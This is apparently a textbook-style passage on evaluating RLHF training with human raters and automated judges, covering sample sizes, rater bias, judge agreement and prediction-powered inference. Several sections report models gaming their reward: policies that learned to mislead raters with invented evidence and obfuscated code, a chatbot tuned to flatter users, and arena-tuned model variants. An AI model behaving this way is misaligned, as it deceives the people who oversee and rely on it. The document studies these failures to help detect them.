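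Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50 per cent. If the policy's answer is better on 60 per cent of prompts, and raters pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time, the observed win rate is

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent

More comparisons can compensate for this kind of error, but not for a bias that raters share, such as a preference for confident answers. High agreement between raters won't reveal a shared bias.

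Raters' standards may also shift during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same supervised model and human-written summaries in most batches. A change in the result would have meant that the raters' standards had shifted, but the result stayed roughly constant.

### How many comparisons a checkpoint needs

By the formulas already used for slices, a margin of two points either way takes

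1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 comparisons

and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 52 per cent against 50 takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 comparisons

Ties somewhat reduce the number of comparisons needed, because a tie counts as half a win, which is closer to the average score than a win or a loss. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, the two-point margin of error requires about 1,920 comparisons.

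A published margin of error may be one standard error rather than a 95 per cent interval. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported a human win rate of 51.0 ± 5.0 per cent for its best method against human-written summaries and described the two as on a par. Five points is one standard error for 100 comparisons, and the paper's other margins are also consistent with standard errors. If so, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 41 to 61 per cent, which is too wide to establish that the summaries were equally good.

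The formulas also assume that every comparison is independent, which is untrue when several people judge the same prompt or one person judges many. A standard correction calculates the standard error three times, once grouping the verdicts by prompt, once grouping them by rater and once without grouping, and combines them:

SE² = SE²(by prompt) + SE²(by rater) − SE²(ungrouped)

Grouping multiplies the ungrouped variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts in each group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same group. For example, a study might collect 2,400 verdicts on 800 prompts, with three raters per prompt and 100 verdicts from each of 24 raters. If ρ is 0.3 for verdicts on the same prompt and 0.02 for verdicts by the same rater, the multipliers are 1.6 and 2.98. The combined variance is 1.6 + 2.98 − 1 = 3.58 times the ungrouped variance, so the margin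 of error grows from 2.0 to 3.8 points.

Most of that increase comes from the raters. Even a correlation of 0.02 means that the win rates individual raters would give the policy have a standard deviation of seven points. If 240 raters gave ten verdicts each, with no prompt used twice, the margin would be 2.2 points. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore use many prompts and many raters, and repeat only enough comparisons to measure agreement.

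Testing two checkpoints directly against each other takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against the baseline. If their win rates against the baseline are 60 and 62 per cent, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the better one would win 52.1 per cent of direct comparisons. Detecting that edge takes about 4,400 comparisons. Detecting the two-point difference by testing each against the baseline takes about 9,300 per checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if both tests use the same prompts.

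At three minutes each, 4,900 comparisons take 245 hours. Repeating them for 20 checkpoints would take 4,900 hours, excluding rater training. Booking raters and waiting for data add further delays. Lambert describes a small preference-data contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and says that buyers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead. Developers therefore run human tests only on selected checkpoints, such as those they might release and any on which the quicker measures disagree.

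### What different raters can judge

Four groups of people commonly supply the verdicts, and they can judge different things:

| Raters | Best placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Correctness and omissions in their own field | Scarce, expensive, and may want different things from ordinary users |
| Crowdworkers | Clarity, tone and whether an answer follows instructions | Little time or knowledge for checking claims |
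| Voters in a public arena | Whether an answer suits a request they wrote themselves | Nobody trains them or checks their effort, and developers can tune models to their tastes |
| Users in a product A/B test | Whether a model is useful in everyday work | They may reward flattery, and often discover errors too late to report them |

Voters in a public arena such as Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so their prompts cover a wider range of real requests than a developer could write. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular with one site's voters, who may not resemble the developer's customers.

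In a product A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one, or shows a user two answers and asks which is better. When each user has one model for several weeks, the sample size is the number of users, not the number of messages. Lambert reproduces an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers were almost the same, so OpenAI would have learned very little from the user's choice. Even a large and clear result can be misleading, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests but was later withdrawn because it flattered users.

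### Human preference during overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues provided early direct evidence that human comparisons can detect overoptimisation. They trained policies against one of their earlier reward models, weakening the KL penalty to allow more optimisation, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, human preference fell, although the reward model predicted it would stay high. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people chose.

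One of the posts came from a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The policy wrote a readable summary at a KL divergence of 9 nats, but at 260 nats its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policies used for the paper's main results had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats.

Any reader can see that the later summary is bad, so human comparisons dependably catch this kind of failure. They can miss errors in an answer that is fluent and well organised.

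### When wrong answers become more convincing

Researchers often treat human preference as the final measure of whether training has worked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that measure on tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

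For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study. The researchers used PPO to optimise models with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Participants didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

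| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly changed, so a developer who relied on approval would have mistakenly seen progress. With the task-specific reward, raters' accuracy fell below chance.

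Error rates rose for most raters, including 71 and 76 per cent of the readers in the two QuALITY experiments and 90 per cent of the programmers. The raters did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained QuALITY policy invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test a rater tried, even though it was wrong.

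*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that much of this effect came from flaws in the training setup. The code gave the QuALITY policy only about the first 480 tokens of each story. In the paper's check, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so persuasive writing was the main way to earn reward.

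Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward: the reward rose while accuracy slipped. Their policies answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the new model and the shortened stories, the policy learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

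Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said popular training software commonly shortens texts and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The critics answered that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

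The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least for QuALITY. It is less decisive about the programming result. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that policy. They also did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of what raters approved still stand. Motivated people with relevant skills accepted far more wrong answers from the optimised policies, and the problem could not be seen from their approval alone. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

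### Llama 4 Maverick and the tuning of models for voters

A policy can also win votes without deceiving anyone about facts, by adopting a style that voters enjoy. The emoji-filled version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 is the best-known case. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but this was easy to miss. The programmer Simon Willison at first took the ranking to be that of the released model, and corrected himself in an update to his post. (Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, quotes the sentence he had overlooked.)

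In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its policy. Meta said it experiments with many versions, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised ones. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

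Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before launching Llama 4. The site let companies test several variants and publish only the score of the one they released. Picking the best score partly selects for luck, so the published score will tend to be too high.

To show this, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

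LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, since a 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But it doesn't refute the argument that a company can select for this kind of noise.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more substantially about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points,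 so the best of 50 identical models would lead the average by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. On the Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win 51.6 per cent of the time against an otherwise equal model.

LMArena also argued that this bias disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the variant whose style voters like best. LMArena considers it a good thing that its site helps companies find their best models, but the site does this only to the extent that votes reflect quality.

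Evidence that companies can train models to suit Chatbot Arena is indirect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from nothing to 70 per cent, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an automated judge, rather than people, decided those comparisons. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and many of the critics work for Cohere, which enters models on the site.

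The same selection problem arises inside a company. If a developer runs 2,400 human comparisons on each of five equally good checkpoints, the highest measured win rate will be about 1.2 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again, with new prompts and new raters, before reporting its win rate.

### Helping raters notice errors

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. A QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues gave their raters three. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit determined the benchmark's correct answers, so careful readers can evidently answer these questions. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their study how much each extra minute would help.

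They did not compare raters of different ability either, so the case for using experts is also mostly indirect. The programming students misjudged almost a third of programs even before RLHF, and more experienced specialists might have done better. Letting experts discuss difficult comparisons may matter as much as hiring them, since discussion considerably raised agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. But raters who agree can still be wrong, because a persuasive colleague can mislead a group just as a persuasive answer can.

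Tools help raters only if they catch errors the raters would miss. The students could run each program, but in the pilot study people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained policy's wrong programs often passed them all. APPS supplies about 34 tests per problem, and showing raters the results of those tests would have exposed many more errors. For questions about a text, software could check whether each quotation appears in the source, which would catch invented quotations but not genuine ones used selectively. Researchers have also given raters another model's criticisms or a debate between two models, but Wen and colleagues note that most of these studies did not test the aids on subtle, misleading errors.

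Asking raters separately about correctness and liking keeps a pleasant style from hiding a loss of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. A summary containing anything not in the post could score no more than 5 for accuracy, however well it read. Their trained policies improved on all four measures, and most on coverage. But separate questions only measure what raters believe about accuracy, and those beliefs may be mistaken. Wen and colleagues' raters judged only correctness, with money at stake, yet approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

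A developer can measure how often raters approve wrong answers by including questions with known answers in each human test. With 250 wrong answers per checkpoint, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect rises as large as those in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If approval of wrong answers rises with the win rate, at least some of the apparent improvement comes from persuasion.

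## Checking automated judges against human raters

Human comparisons are too slow and expensive to run at every checkpoint, so developers usually have a language model compare most of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how well these judges match people. The judges, including GPT-4, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, also compared answers to these questions. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and automated judging has since become standard.

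An automated judge can agree with human raters about individual answers, the ranking of several models, or how much a policy has improved since an earlier checkpoint. Developers need to check each kind of agreement separately, because a judge that does well on individual answers and rankings can still be wrong about how much the policy has improved.

### Running a judge

For each comparison, the judge receives the user's prompt, both answers and a rubric, which describes what makes one answer better than another. It then picks an answer or declares a tie. The rubric should match the human raters' instructions. Otherwise, the judge and a person may disagree only because they used different criteria.

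A judge can also score one answer at a time. Zheng and colleagues note that this scales better to many models, because the number of possible pairs grows quadratically. They also note that it can miss small differences and that the scores may shift if the judge model changes. Direct comparison is usually the better choice in a training run, because every checkpoint is compared with the same baseline and the number of pairs stays manageable.

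Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to judges in both orders. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent for 65 per cent of pairs, GPT-3.5's for 46 per cent and Claude v1's for 24 per cent. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a tie unless the same answer wins both times. For example, the policy's answer might win in both orders for 450 of 1,000 pairs, lose in both for 350, and win only when shown first for the other 200. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 55 per cent. If the policy's answer had always come first, the win rate would have been 65 per cent.

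Automated judges can also be misled by wrong answers to problems they are able to solve. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and its solution was then included in the judging prompt.

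With three good sample verdicts in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent. But *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), which used questions about videos, found that samples that mostly accept the answer make a judge more lenient without improving its agreement with people. Samples that mostly reject the answer did not make it correspondingly stricter. As with refusal graders, the judge's version, rubric and sample verdicts should stay the same for the whole run.

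### Biases that remain

Running each comparison in both orders does not remove a judge's bias towards long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4. A length-controlled win rate can remove part of this bias afterwards.

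Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than human raters did, and for Claude v1 the difference was about 25 per cent. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not show whether judges favour their own answers. In a training run, the policy and the reference model usually belong to the same family, so a constant preference for that family would partly cancel out, unless training made the policy's answers more like the judge's own.

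More capable judges still have such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 types of bias, including length and position, and found that most had severe biases of many kinds. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when Anthropic released it in 2025, was highly susceptible to several.

### Agreement on individual comparisons

The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

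kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people prefer a late checkpoint to the reference model 80 per cent of the time, and the judge prefers it 90 per cent of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of comparisons. An observed agreement of 80 per cent therefore gives a kappa of 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. Early in training, when both choose each model half the time, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

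Human raters sometimes disagree, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with how often they agree with each other. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Those figures exclude ties and comparisons where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers, which together made up more than a third of the judge–human comparisons. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 per cent of the time and people agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random verdicts.

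An automated judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other because it is less erratic. If two people each independently pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on 82 per cent of comparisons, but a judge that always picks the better answer will agree with each of them on 90 per cent.

More recent results depend heavily on the task. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kappa between the judge and people ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between human annotators. The task was to judge whether an answer about a video was acceptable, which may be quite different from comparing chat answers.

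Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how closely that person's verdict matches the remaining annotators' verdicts, and do the same for the judge.
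2. Calculate how often the judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The researchers used 0.2 when the annotators were experts and 0.1 when they were crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

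Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge matches the other annotators better than one annotator does 15 times and worse 20 times, with 65 draws. Counting draws, the judge does at least as well as the annotator on 80 per cent of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85 per cent. With ε = 0.2, the judge counts as beating this annotator despite doing slightly worse (t = −2.5), but with ε = 0.1 it doesn't (t = −0.8). The result therefore depends on ε, which is how much accuracy a developer will give up for the lower cost.

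None of the six judges passed the test on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had found GPT-4 comparable to people. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68 per cent of the comparisons in the sample, while pairs of annotators agreed on 66 per cent. It still failed to beat any of the three experts. Failing the test is weaker evidence against a judge than it sounds, because most of these comparisons had only two annotators, so leaving one out meant comparing the judge with a single person's opinion. Calderon and colleagues also note that judges are less likely to pass when annotators disagree. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, no judge passed until the researchers added four sample ratings to the prompt. Two models then passed.

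The original test requires the same people to label the same items, whereas crowdworkers usually each label a different batch. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts on each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups tested, and the result depended mainly on the task, so it makes sense for developers to run the test on their own prompts.

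### Agreement on the ranking of models

A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank models correctly if its mistakes cancel out over many comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes between 20 models to measure how well reward models and automated judges match both individual votes and the overall human ranking. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Arena-Hard judging prompt agreed with only 67 per cent of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. With AlpacaEval's prompt, it agreed with 65 per cent of votes and its rank correlation fell to 0.85. A rule that always chose the longer answer agreed with 60 per cent of votes, more than some of the reward models did, but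 had a rank correlation of only 0.34.

Frick and colleagues then tested which of these measures predicts the result of training. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO. They entered the nine trained copies anonymously in Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 human votes in six days.

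| Reward model | Agreement with votes, hard prompts | Rank correlation, hard prompts | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
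| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178, so training against four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Skywork-Gemma-27B had ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table, yet the policy trained against it finished near the bottom. In this table, the Arena score has a correlation of 0.71 with agreement on individual votes and −0.05 with rank correlation. Across all the prompts, agreement on individual votes was also the best predictor, and rank correlation had almost no predictive value. For these top reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the results of training.

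Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker prompt categories predicted the result better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The evidence is thin. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers compared many measures before reporting the best. They also trained only one base model, using DPO, which carries less risk of overoptimisation than PPO.

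OffsetBias-8B produced a good policy despite below-average accuracy, so accuracy cannot be the whole explanation either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse a measure because some reward errors affect training differently from others, which would help to explain this result.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* suggests using accuracy to choose a grader for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing models. Rank correlation is therefore the measure for a judge that only monitors a training run, but a high rank correlation across 20 assorted models doesn't show that the judge can rank neighbouring checkpoints, which are usually closely matched. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones.

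### When the judge's errors change during training

The arithmetic for refusal graders also applies here. Let sensitivity be the share of comparisons won by the policy in people's view that the judge also gives to the policy, and specificity the share won by the baseline that the judge also gives to the baseline. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the judge's win rate is

0.85 × true win rate + 0.25 × (1 − true win rate)

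If the true win rate rises from 50 to 60 to 70 per cent, the win rate measured by the judge rises from 55 to 61 to 67. The judge overstates the policy's performance at first and understates it later, although its error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the point at which the two win rates are equal, which is 62.5 per cent here. The judge still ranks the checkpoints correctly, but it measures each ten-point gain as six points.

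Constant error rates also make it easy to convert a threshold for true performance into one for the judge's verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to do this after estimating the rates from a small labelled set. In the example, a true win rate of 50 per cent corresponds to 55 per cent from the judge, so a checkpoint that scores 53 per cent with the judge is losing to the baseline.

All this fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the true win rate falls from 52 to 50 per cent while the policy learns a confident tone that the judge overrates, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.75 to 0.65. The judge's win rate then rises from 56 to 60 per cent, so the policy appears to improve when it is getting worse. The judge's agreement with people drops only from 80 to 75 per cent, which could easily pass unnoticed.

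Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are the most serious of the three problems for a developer following a training run. Random mistakes on individual answers average out, and a constant bias leaves the order of the checkpoints intact. But optimisation shifts the policy's answers towards whatever earns reward. If the judge and the reward model overrate the same features, the judge's error will grow as training proceeds and will look like improvement.

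Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed how much a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fiedler measured each judge by Youden's J, here sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

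| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. This doesn't look like family favouritism, since Mistral's model showed the same difference. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them can make the results less accurate, because the correction divides by J, and a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In Fiedler's case study, one such correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

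Fiedler compared two separately developed models, Gemma and Qwen, whereas checkpoints from one run will usually resemble each other more closely. But nobody had optimised either model against a reward that shared the judge's preferences, as can happen during a training run, so a developer can't assume that error rates measured at the start of a run still hold at the end.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85 per cent agreement with human raters can still be wrong about a model's average score by up to 15 points in either direction. The error is that large only when every disagreement favours the same side. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to do this, but training against a related reward makes it more likely.

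A judge can also misrank policies that have become more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and it grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. An early checkpoint gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a later one gets those 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong, so it scores the early checkpoint at 95 and the later one at 90, when the true scores are 85 and 90. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate on MMLU, graded the ten best models on that test, it got their order badly wrong.

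### Why a related judge is not independent

According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use judges' verdicts to compare models and, in post-training, for reward modelling, filtering synthetic data and other tasks. If the same judge labels the preference data and then assesses the policy, the reward model learns the judge's mistakes, the policy learns to exploit them, and the judge gives the resulting outputs high scores.

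Using a different model as the judge only partly removes its link to the reward model, because the two may have learned from the same human preferences or may share a prompt format, as with DeepSeek-R1. A judge from another company, with a separately written rubric, is safer.

A developer can use human labels to check whether the judge shares the reward model's errors. The developer groups the labelled comparisons by how much the proxy reward favours the policy's answer over the baseline's, then subtracts the human win rate from the judge's in each group. If the judge overstates the win rate by 2 points where the proxy rewards are close and by 12 points where they strongly favour the policy, the judge and the reward model probably share errors. Collecting more comparisons from that judge would make its win rate more precise but would not remove the bias.

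### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can combine many cheap verdicts from the judge with a smaller number of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this that gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the accuracy of the predictions. For a win rate, the estimate is

judge's mean on many comparisons + mean of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on a labelled subset

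Suppose an automated judge gives the policy a win rate of 58 per cent on 5,000 comparisons. On 500 others, the judge gives 57 per cent and human raters give 52 per cent. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by about 5 points, and the corrected estimate for the 5,000 comparisons is 58 − 5, or 53 per cent.

The precision depends on how often the judge and people agree. With N comparisons judged only by the model and n labelled by people as well, Dorner and colleagues give the squared standard error as

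variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n

For simplicity, suppose there are no ties. Each difference is then 0 when the judge and the person agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. At 75 per cent agreement, the variance of the differences is 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475, so the standard error is

√( 0.58 × 0.42 / 5,000 + 0.2475 / 500 ) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 500), or 2.2 points, so adding 5,000 verdicts from the judge has gained nothing. At 90 per cent agreement, the standard error of the combined estimate falls to 1.6 points.

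The judge's uncorrected result would have a 95 per cent interval of 56.6 to 59.4 per cent, which looks like a clear win for the policy but excludes the corrected estimate of 53 per cent. At 90 per cent agreement, the corrected interval is much wider, from about 49.9 to 56.1 per cent, so the policy may be no better than the baseline.

The labelled comparisons have to be a random sample from the same set of prompts. If people label only the cases that look suspicious, the measured gap will be too large. The method also corrects the judge only towards the human raters' choices, so if a fluent wrong answer persuades the raters too, the corrected win rate will include their mistake.

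### How many human labels a judge can save

A weak judge's verdicts can add more noise than information, so a tuned version of the method gives them less weight:

human mean on the labelled subset + λ × (judge's mean on the other comparisons − judge's mean on the labelled subset)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The value that minimises the standard error is

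λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ( (1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts )

| | Agreement 75% | Agreement 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Estimated win rate | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| Standard error, original method | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, tuned method | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge | About 650 | About 1,200 |

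With the best λ, the judge never makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. But a mediocre judge adds little precision, however many verdicts it gives. Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. When both the judge and people choose each side about half the time, ρ is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. At 67 per cent agreement, the level Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on the hard Arena prompts, ρ would be 0.34 and 500 labels would be worth at most about 565. Doubling their value would require agreement of about 85 per cent.

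Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A company training its most capable model is likely to be in this position, since any available judge may be weaker than the policy. The same limit applies to a win rate if the judge does better than chance but agrees with people less often than the policy wins. It does not apply to the 90 per cent column, because the win rate there is only about 52 per cent. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. A developer training a small model with a far larger judge may therefore save more.

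### A schedule for one training run

Because a judge's errors can depend on the policy, each corrected win rate needs human labels from the checkpoint it describes. Five hundred labels at each of 20 checkpoints would be 10,000 comparisons, so it makes sense to have the judge assess every checkpoint and people only some of them:

| Stage | Automated judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compares two existing models in both orders | Label 500 of the comparisons, with at least three people each on about 100 |
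| Every checkpoint | Compares the policy with the baseline on the same 5,000 prompts | None |
| Every fifth checkpoint | The same | Label 500 comparisons chosen at random |
| Any checkpoint where the judge's result looks doubtful | The same, plus a second judge unrelated to the reward model | Label 500 or more comparisons chosen at random |

For 20 checkpoints, the scheduled rounds need 2,500 comparisons, or 125 hours at three minutes each, plus the extra labels on the shared items. A result may look doubtful because the judge's win rate has jumped, answers have suddenly got longer, or test scores are falling while the judge's win rate rises.

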